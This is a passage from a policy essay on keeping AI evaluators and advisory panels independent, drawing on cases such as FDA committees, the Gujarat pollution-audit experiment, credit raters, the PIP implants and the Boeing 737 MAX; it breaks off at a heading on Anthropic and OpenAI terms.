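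The board reversed this advice three months later. At a meeting on March 29 and 30, 2012, the members voted unanimously to support publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The majority said they had new information from the revised papers, which made clear that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed, and had heard more about how the results could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to share the withheld details with only the scientists who needed them, so the compromise the board had recommended in 2011 was no longer practical.

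Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the board. The letter, which soon leaked, argued that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. He wrote that the board had heard at length from researchers with an interest in publication and too little from disinterested experts who saw the risks differently.

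Both accounts could be true. The new data were real, and six members still voted against Fouchier's paper, so the meeting was more than a formality. But members can't easily tell whether they changed their minds because the evidence improved or because somebody chose which evidence they heard. A panel evaluating AI can reduce this problem by letting members inclined to disagree choose some witnesses, and by writing its own question from the material the government sends. It should also ask which options officials have already ruled out, and why.

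NSABB's later history shows how the powers to appoint, dismiss and consult a panel combine. In summer 2014, when federal laboratories were admitting to accidents with anthrax and bird flu, NIH dismissed 11 of the board's members, about half. NIH called this routine turnover, and many of the 11 had served well beyond their original terms. But the board had not met since 2012, so its most experienced members left without discussing the accidents together. That October the government paused funding for some of the riskiest virus research and asked the new board for advice about it. The board has continued to work mostly on request, and in early 2023 it finished another review the government had ordered. In May 2025 President Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy that grew out of that review.

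### Not asking

An agency can quietly avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) counted 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2010 and 2021. The annual number fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the number that included a vote on a new drug fell from 26 to 8. The paper also cites an earlier study, which found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

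When the FDA did consult its advisory committees, its actions matched 88% of their votes. This could be because the committees are persuasive, because their members are good at predicting what the FDA will do, or because the agency arranges meetings to support what it already plans, and the figures don't show which.

When the FDA and a committee disagreed, the FDA usually ended up approving the drug. By November 2022 it had gone against 25 of 207 votes on new drugs, and in 20 of those cases it had approved a drug that the committee opposed. But this result depends heavily on when the disagreements are counted. One year after the votes, most disagreements were keeping a drug off the market, because the FDA had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs that committees favored and had approved only eight of the 66 they opposed. The median gap between a negative vote and approval was 700 days, long enough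 for a company to run another trial.

The committees lost the chance to judge the new evidence. The FDA eventually approved 26 drugs that a committee had at first opposed, but it went back to the committee for only six of them, and the members voted in favor each time. This suggests that asking again would not have blocked many good drugs, though the FDA may have gone back only when it expected a favorable vote.

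The FDA has a practical reason to hold fewer meetings, because each one takes a lot of preparation. It has also had embarrassing experiences with committees. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after a committee had voted almost unanimously against it. Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the study, resigned from that committee in protest, so he was not a neutral observer, but anyone can check the study's counts against the public minutes.

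A duty to consult helps only if it is strict. Since 2007, US law has required the FDA either to consult a committee before approving a drug with a new active ingredient or to explain in the approval letter why it did not. The number of meetings fell anyway, because a short explanation takes much less work than a meeting. The duty had more effect in the vaccine case. Kennedy changed the advice on COVID vaccines in May 2025 without consulting ACIP, and in January 2026 the health department cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, again without consulting it. Murphy suspended the January change partly because the government had bypassed the committee, and the government did not appeal that part of the ruling.

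An AI panel should therefore have a list of events that automatically trigger a review, such as a serious incident or a developer's first model above a set level of capability. The list has to be short, because a small panel can't review every case properly. If the panel has rejected a system and the developer returns with new tests, the same panel should review them.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act prevents

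Most of these committees come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers outside groups that advise the executive branch. Each committee needs a charter and must normally announce its meetings 15 days ahead, hold them in public, keep minutes and release its papers, although exemptions allow closed sessions. Its members must be fairly balanced in points of view and suited to the committee's work. The agency must also keep the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice.

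The openness rules work fairly well. Of the 409 FDA meetings, only two were so closed that Daval and colleagues could not tell what they were about. The Act can't make an agency hold meetings, but it lets outsiders notice when the meetings stop.

The balance rule is harder to apply. It could mean that every opinion deserves a seat, however few experts share it. Murphy took it to mean the range of views within "the relevant expert community," which non-experts cannot represent. That reading works for vaccines, where the charter defines the relevant expertise. In AI, people disagree about who belongs to the expert community, and some regard the specialists in catastrophic risk as a clique. A charter for an AI panel should therefore list the kinds of knowledge the panel needs, such as virology or experience of testing models, because a court can check for those more easily than for a balance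 of opinions.

A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who has suffered a legal injury, and Woodward and Zorn argue that an unbalanced committee does not by itself injure anyone. The medical groups could point to the extra unpaid work that the new vaccine advice gave doctors. It is less clear who could show such a loss if a government packed a panel on AI and biological weapons. Woodward and Zorn also argue that Kennedy's appointments differ from Pruitt's bar because Pruitt issued a single written directive, while Kennedy made separate choices over several months. If the courts accept this, an official who never writes the policy down will be harder to challenge.

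The Act largely does not cover dismissals or the choice of what question a panel is asked. It sets no minimum term for members, and agencies can weaken some of the regulations that implement it. In December 2025, for instance, the government dropped a regulation requiring agencies to draw up a plan for balanced membership when they set up or renewed a committee.

The Act may also stop protecting a panel once the panel has real power. In the *Scheduling Order* (2026), Murphy asked both sides whether the Act still covered ACIP, because the Supreme Court had said in 2025 that a similar health task force stopped being an advisory committee when Congress made its recommendations binding. Both sides agreed that it did. But the Act might well not cover a federal AI panel whose verdict could block a model, and it doesn't cover the private organizations that Connecticut will approve, since it applies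 only to federal advisers. Lawmakers who want openness and balance from bodies like these have to write both into the law that creates them.

### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard covers all four powers, and officials can get around each of them.

| Safeguard | Power it limits | How officials can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Choosing members | Dismiss members early or add seats |
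| Removal only for cause | Removing members | Stop calling meetings until terms run out |
| Several nominating bodies | Choosing members | Leave seats empty or reject nominees |
| Right to take up a question unasked | Setting the question and not asking | Ignore the findings or cut the panel's staff |

*Staggered terms* end at different times, so no government can replace every member at once. On a hypothetical 12-member panel with six-year terms and two vacancies a year, a new government could not appoint a majority until its fourth round of appointments. The schedule also has to bind the outgoing government. If the law had let the Biden administration fill only four or five ACIP seats in 2024 instead of 13, the Trump administration would have had less reason to complain.

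Terms on the EU's Scientific Panel are not staggered. All 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, so the European Commission can replace the whole panel in 2028, after seeing how it behaves. Members who want a second term may avoid annoying the Commission before then. A single longer term would remove that incentive and use up a small pool of candidates more slowly. If a panel of seven draws on 30 people who may each serve only once, the pool lasts less than nine years with two-year terms and almost 26 years with six-year terms.

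*Removal only for cause* means that a government can dismiss a member for misconduct, neglect of duty or an undeclared tie, but not for an unwelcome opinion. Under this rule, Kennedy would have had to prove a conflict against each of ACIP's 17 members separately. Without it, staggered terms offer little protection, because a government can dismiss all the members before their terms end, as Kennedy did. In the United States, the more power a panel has, the harder it is to protect its members legally in this way. In the same 2025 case, the Supreme Court upheld the way the task force's members are appointed partly because the health secretary can remove them at will and review their recommendations. A federal AI panel with both binding powers and protected members might therefore need its members confirmed by the Senate. A purely advisory panel should face fewer legal obstacles.

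*Having several nominating bodies* makes it harder for one official to fill a panel with allies. For the EPA's clean air committee, Congress requires at least one physician, one member of the National Academy of Sciences and one person representing state air pollution agencies. These requirements guarantee some variety, but the EPA's administrator still makes every appointment. Letting outside bodies fill some seats themselves would be a stronger safeguard. On a panel for AI in medicine, these could be a medical academy, a public health association and a standards institute. In a small field, though, the same few people may run all the nominating bodies, which would leave the panel independent of the government but not of its own profession. An agency can also commission a study from the National Academies, which choose their own committees. Federal law forbids agencies to use that advice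 if they managed or controlled the committee, but the agency still pays for the study and usually drafts the question.

*The right to take up a question without being asked* is the rarest of these safeguards, and the EU panel has a version of it. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office under the AI Act when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. It must give reasons and describe the facts. This right is much stronger than an invitation to suggest topics, because the European Commission cannot stop the panel from sending an alert. When the Commission asked members in November 2026 to propose future work "for discussion with the AI Office," it could decline every proposal.

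The Commission still decides whether to act on an alert, and it appointed everyone who can send one. It would help if the AI Office had to publish an answer to each alert within a fixed time, say 30 days, with any dangerous details removed. The panel also needs enough information to know when something is wrong, which it may lack if a developer keeps a test result to itself.

For a new AI panel with limited political support, protection from dismissal and the right to raise a question probably matter more than an elaborate nomination process. Even a mediocre panel will sometimes embarrass a government into acting if it can speak up. Choosing excellent members gives a panel no influence if nobody consults it.

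### Whether governments should be free to change their advisers

There is a serious case against these safeguards, because they all limit an elected government and nobody elected the experts. The experts' advice often includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and voters have as much right to an opinion on that as any virologist does. If an outgoing government can fill a panel with people who share its outlook and protect them from dismissal, it can keep influencing policy for years after losing an election. The panel may also be wrong, or belong to a single school of thought, and someone has to be able to correct it.

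But a government that disagrees with its advisers can usually overrule them. The CDC's director was free to reject ACIP's recommendations, and the FDA approved 20 drugs against its committees' advice. Overruling experts in public is politically difficult because the government has to explain itself. If it replaces the experts instead, it can make the same decision and present it as scientific advice, and the public loses the warning that an open disagreement would have given.

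This reply is weaker when the advice has legal force. ACIP draws up the list of vaccines used by the federal program that buys them for children from poorer families, so a government couldn't always get its way there just by rejecting advice. The more a panel can decide by itself, the stronger the case for letting elected officials choose its members, at regular intervals and with published reasons. Officials have much less reason to interfere with a panel that only reports its findings.

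Dismissing whole panels also shrinks the pool of people willing to serve. The EPA dismissed all the members of its committees twice in four years, so a scientist invited to join one can expect to serve only until the next change of president. In a field with 30 qualified people, dismissing a seven-member panel twice would remove 14 of them, and some would not serve again.

An AI panel can keep the technical judgment of how large a risk is separate from the political judgment of how much risk to accept. Suppose a government tolerates a one in 10,000 chance per year that a certain model contributes to a major biological attack. A new government, elected on a promise to speed up AI, has the right to raise that limit to one in 1,000 if it does so openly. If the panel then estimates the chance at one in 500, the government can still approve the model through a published override, ask a second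 group to check the estimate, or appoint people with different views as seats fall vacant. It should not be able to dismiss the panel's seven members and ask seven others for a lower estimate.

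## Deciding who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that is protected from dismissal still needs money to operate. A government committee usually has a budget, but many organizations that test AI systems are private and rely on fees, grants or donations. Someone setting up an evaluation system can choose among four payment arrangements, each of which makes the evaluator depend on a different party.

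| Arrangement | Example | Whom the evaluator depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | Illinois audits, EU notified bodies, New York City bias audits | The developer, for repeat business |
| The developer pays, but another party assigns | Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat since 2015 | Whoever makes the assignments |
| A levy on developers funds a common pool | The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose | The fund's administrator and the lawmakers who set the levy |
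| Government or philanthropy pays | Public AI safety institutes, nonprofit evaluators | The officials who set the budget, or the donors |

The developer is the worst of these parties to depend on, because it has the most to lose from a bad result and can drop an evaluator without giving a reason. Existing rules deal mainly with the crudest form of this problem, fees that depend on the findings. Illinois and California forbid such fees, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks embedded evaluators to refuse them and to have no other significant business with the developer. But a developer can obey all of these rules and still hire someone else after a harsh report. A commenter quoted in *Required Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, thought that market incentives, if they have any effect, "likely tilt towards incentivizing lax audits".

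### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factory audits. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for a false report.

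Hardly anyone trusted the audits, not even the board. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (just under $500 at the time) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

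Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

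Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% of the plants over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a made-up number looks plausible. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

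The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors working under those rules still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit (39%, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements).

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research center whose affiliates ran the experiment, puts the drop at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

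The most useful result for a small pool of evaluators comes from the audit firms that worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Gujarat therefore got more honest audits from the same auditors, which matters in a field that has no replacements for its evaluators.

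### Why nobody knows which part worked

The experiment tested the changes together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Paying auditors centrally without assigning them to plants would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors without paying them a fair price would leave them unable to afford the measurements. If auditors were paid more but there were no repeat checks, a plant could easily undermine the higher pay with a side payment.

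A hypothetical example shows how independent assignment and repeat evaluations reinforce each other. An evaluator earns $300,000 a year from an AI developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of another year's work from 90% to 40%, so honesty costs it $150,000 on average. If it files a false report, there is a 20% chance that a second team will repeat the work and expose it, costing it a license worth $500,000. A false report therefore costs it $100,000 on average, which is still less than honesty does. If someone other than the developer assigns the work, honesty no longer costs the evaluator future income, and the same 20% chance of a check is enough to deter a false report unless the developer secretly offers more than $100,000.

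There is some evidence about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but nobody randomized its timing, so another change that year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized checks could happen there too. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, because firms that earned more under the new rules kept underreporting elsewhere.

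Gujarat's 2015 statewide audit reform differed somewhat from the experiment. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose, and plants pay a fixed fee, whereas the experiment used funds raised for the study. The new guidelines also require checks on auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains that India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment. The 80% figure comes from the original experiment and may not hold for either later system.

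The Gujarat result may not carry over to AI either. Two teams testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon may disagree for honest reasons, which is less likely when two teams measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Gujarat also had 34 audit firms in the second year, far more than most specialized AI fields have. And its board was willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so an honest report of heavy pollution could be expensive for a plant. The case for assigning evaluators is still strong, but AI developers are unlikely to behave better if the regulator ignores the reports.

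### More competition among credit raters

Competition can reward lenient evaluators when the party being evaluated pays them, though some governments hope it will keep evaluators honest because customers will leave a careless one. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency would go to another.

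Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied ordinary corporate bonds, a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated. In the median industry, a third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare industries.

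The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share, and those ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default. In one comparison, poorly rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as well-rated ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn's results fit the theory that an agency has reason to protect its reputation if it expects large future profits from it, and that a new competitor reduces those profits. Because defaults are rare and often years away, investors are slow to learn which agency was right. Shopping around for ratings is a less likely explanation, since the two older agencies also rated nearly every bond that Fitch did.

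The main doubt is whether Fitch caused the decline, since it might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out in several ways, for example by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone. But Bae, Kang and Wang, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. Later research, described in *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), starts from the prediction that ratings become stricter where the global agencies have more market power, which is closer to Becker and Milbourn's prediction.

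It isn't settled whether competition made ratings worse, but the evidence gives no reason to expect competition to make evaluators stricter. Licensing more AI evaluators would relieve a shortage, but it would also give developers more chances to find a lenient one as long as they choose who evaluates them.

### The PIP breast implants

A certifier may see little when the manufacturer hires it, as a case from Europe's medical device industry shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to certify the quality system behind its silicone breast implants. For years PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone in its approved design. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited eight times, always with notice, and never checked PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

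French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received them. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

The payment arrangement may not have been to blame. PIP deceived its certifier, and I know of no evidence that TÜV Rheinland ignored problems to keep a customer.

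The lawsuits against TÜV Rheinland were about negligence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found the company negligent in 2021.

A certifier that competes for customers has little reason to pay for checks the law doesn't require. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The manufacturer still picks and pays the notified body that certifies its devices, although backlogs make it harder to switch. The EU therefore has something like Gujarat's surprise checks, but it doesn't assign certifiers at random as Gujarat did.

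### New York City's hiring audits

A more basic problem with New York City's law on hiring tools is that many employers may not be buying audits at all. The city has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must publish a summary of a bias audit from the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but one of them chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

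In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law requiring these reports, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

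Existing audits are narrow. At a National Academies workshop, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology recalled asking why the law left out disability and being told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure (*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). The law also doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that performs badly.

An employer in this position can save money by deciding that the law doesn't apply to its tool, and changing who pays the auditor would not fix that. Arguing about who assigns the auditors would be worthwhile only once the city kept its own list of covered tools and checked it.

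### Who paid for FrontierMath

Payment can also give the funder an advantage without making the evaluator lenient. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the funding the same day, in a revised version of its paper.

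Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Epoch explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but both the model version and the test conditions were different. The harm came from the secrecy, because outsiders couldn't take into account a link they didn't know about. A benchmark's funders, and what each of them can see, should be public from the start.

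In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave and colleagues cite FrontierMath as an example of how a sponsor might learn what a benchmark rewards before its competitors do. They did not simulate that case, but they did simulate an evaluator that earns money from the developers it scores. In the simulation, developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and publish only the best score, and those who paid also got early information about how new benchmarks would award points.

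The simulation ran in two modes, with decisions made by fixed rules in one and by language models in the other. With a paid evaluator, the AI market's concentration, on an index from 0 to 1, rose by 0.041 under fixed rules and fell by 0.029 under language models. Neither result is good evidence about real markets. The first comes from 30 runs and could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.20), and the second comes from only two runs.

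In both language-model runs, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction grew slightly. The simulated evaluator never adjusts a score to please a customer, so the test doesn't measure leniency. It does point to another risk, that an evaluator who reports every score honestly can still mislead the public by letting customers choose which one to publish. If a model's measured score varies randomly from one try to the next, the best of ten tries will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one.

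### Donors and governments

Nonprofit evaluators can rely on donations instead of fees, but then they depend on their donors. Bak-Coleman objects that the AEF-1 standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a father invests in his children's AI company, and the father's charity later funds his son's evaluation firm.

A donor who owns shares in an AI developer may want a lenient report, but some people who got rich from AI companies fund evaluators because they worry about what those companies are building. Readers can't weigh either motive if they don't know about the shares. An evaluator could ask anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its budget to declare any large stake in a developer, and publish the answers.

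Government funding removes the developer's influence but lets officials cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrasses them, which draws less attention than dismissing a panel. One partial solution is to combine funders with different interests. The Health Effects Institute, which Kalkar and colleagues offer as a model, studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry. Separate committees oversee and review the research, independently of the sponsors and each other.

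A developer can also pay an evaluator in free computing and model access. METR's Hugging Face inquiry showed that an evaluator may be unable to work without that access. A payment rule should count the computing and the access at their market price.

### Scoring evaluators' independence

The EU's AI Office wants to improve the first arrangement by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models will still engage their own evaluators. The office presented a proposal at an online workshop on July 15, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence." The office says its current views may change.

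A score has an advantage over a simple ban because financial dependence is a matter of degree. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from one developer can afford to lose that money, but one that gets 60% probably can't. A ban on any financial link would treat the two alike.

But a score doesn't change who chooses the evaluator. If the office sets a pass mark, a developer can still pick the most accommodating evaluator above it. A score that measured only paperwork could also rate evaluators as independent when they aren't, as could have happened under Gujarat's old system, which had plenty of formal safeguards. It would be better to base part of the score on whether an evaluator's past findings held up when somebody repeated the work.

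The office also took advice from the people it plans to score, which is hard to avoid in a small field. Experts from 19 organizations took part, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people with experience of evaluating these models or a strong record of writing about it. Existing evaluators therefore helped shape a system that could keep newcomers out. The proposal doesn't cover the Scientific Panel or experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

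### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Under their plan, a law would make AI companies pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. The administrator would sit within the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governance, with no role for developers or evaluators. Another public body would approve its budget and fees.

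Evaluators would compete for each assignment by submitting a plan of the tests they intend to run. The plans would go to a committee whose members serve fixed terms and recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. The committee would first check whether each bidder was competent and secure, and would compare costs only among those that were. If several qualified, the work could rotate among them. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick a replacement.

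The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered its final assessment. It would pay nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. It could still pay a bonus like Gujarat's, which rewarded auditors for matching the repeat measurements rather than for reporting more pollution.

The existing models that Kalkar and colleagues cite support parts of this plan. Public companies in the United States must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which shows that a compulsory levy can work. But the board oversees auditors, whom companies still hire and pay themselves. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and choose the reviewer, and the firm pays. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, is funded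 through a trust that started with $130 million. The trust distances Meta from individual decisions, but it needs occasional top-ups, which only Meta provides.

The fees that drug companies pay the FDA, another proposed model for an AI levy, are compulsory, but the companies still have some influence over them. The law behind the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry, including the agency's deadlines for reviewing drugs. An AI levy should therefore have no expiry date, and developers shouldn't be able to bargain over how fast evaluators work.

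The fund's greatest weakness is that it could become almost every evaluator's main customer. Evaluators can now work for another developer if they annoy one, but they might get no work at all if they annoy the fund's administrator. The administrator therefore needs the same protections from political capture as a panel, and it should publish its reasons for each assignment. When several evaluators are qualified for a job, choosing one at random would be safer than letting a committee decide, because nobody could use a fair draw to reward a friend.

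### A small levy budget

Suppose a fund pays for ten biosecurity evaluations a year of new models from four developers. It could divide its money among the five accounts that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. The amounts are invented.

| Account | What it pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Ten evaluations at $600,000 each | $6.0 million |
| Protected reserve | Two repeat evaluations at $400,000 each, plus $700,000 for incidents | $1.5 million |
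| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable tests and training for biologists new to AI | $1.2 million |
| Public reporting | A yearly summary of the findings | $0.3 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and a financial audit | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $10.0 million |

If the developers have yearly revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion, a levy of 0.0125% raises the full $10 million. The largest developer pays $5 million and the smallest $250,000. If the largest stopped paying for six months while it fought the levy in court, the fund would be $2.5 million short. The law should require an extra $2.5 million to be collected in the first year as a reserve for such disputes, so that the administrator never has to cancel a developer's evaluation because that developer hasn't paid.

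With two repeat evaluations, each original has a 20% chance of being checked, as in Gujarat. University laboratories that take no other work from the fund should do the repeats. If the evaluators checked one another, each would have a reason to be lenient with an evaluator that might check its work next year.

An accuracy bonus would be premature at this scale. If five evaluators each did two evaluations a year, each would have only a 38% chance of a repeat check that year, so the administrator would usually have no basis for awarding the bonus. A flat fee is better until the fund has several years of results, or enough test cases with planted flaws to measure accuracy directly.

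## Getting evidence that the developer controls

A well-funded evaluator with no ties to a developer can still reach the wrong answer, because the developer usually decides what the evaluator sees, when it sees it and what it may publish. The developer can steer a panel this way without rewarding its members. If they receive only reassuring test results, they can honestly conclude that a dangerous system is safe.

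Suppose a developer has run 20 tests on a model and six went badly, but a panel has time to examine only five. If the panel picks the five at random, it has about a 13% chance of seeing none of the bad results. If the developer picks them, it can leave out all the bad results without altering any. The developer could also hand over the bad results the evening before the panel decides, or show the panel everything and forbid it to publish the most important part.

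### Too little information, or too much

The law professor Wendy Wagner described the opposite tactic in a 2010 *Duke Law Journal* article. Wagner called it *information capture*, the use of excessive information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. US agencies must respond to significant comments on the rules they propose, and a court may overturn a rule if the agency overlooks one. Companies therefore have good reason to send long technical submissions, and the process does little to limit their length. Agency staff spend their time on whatever arrives, while groups that can't afford their own engineers drop out. Courts avoid the same problem by capping the length of briefs.

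In 2011 Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters published a study of about 90 federal rules on toxic air pollutants. Industry had far more contact with the EPA than public interest groups did before the agency proposed a rule, and public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. The study shows who took part, but it is weaker evidence of who influenced the rules.

An AI evaluator can lack access to important information and still have more records than it can easily review. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both problems could limit the findings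 even if OpenAI intended neither.

A panel can guard against both by asking for an index of every test the developer has run and drawing its own sample from it. It should also ask for a short summary signed by a named executive, so that the company can't bury bad results in thousands of pages and later say it disclosed them.

### What the regulator didn't know about the 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own staff for evidence. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

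The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. US law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

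Boeing's first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. During development in 2016, engineers extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabilizer about four times as far. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but the officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

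In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A House committee found that several of the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. They may have had reason to keep quiet, since 39% of those who answered a 2016 company survey reported undue pressure.

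Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and managers may not interfere with these employees or stop them from talking to the agency. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on new critical features.

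The act kept delegation because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do without it. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's new arrangements were better but still left room for retaliation, for instance over salaries. A disclosure duty therefore helps less if the people who know the facts depend on the company for their pay.

Developers also change AI models, often more than once, between an evaluation and a release. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to the version the evaluator examined and requiring a reassessment when the developer updates the model. If the FAA had applied this rule to MCAS, its early review would not have covered the version that went into service.

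### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

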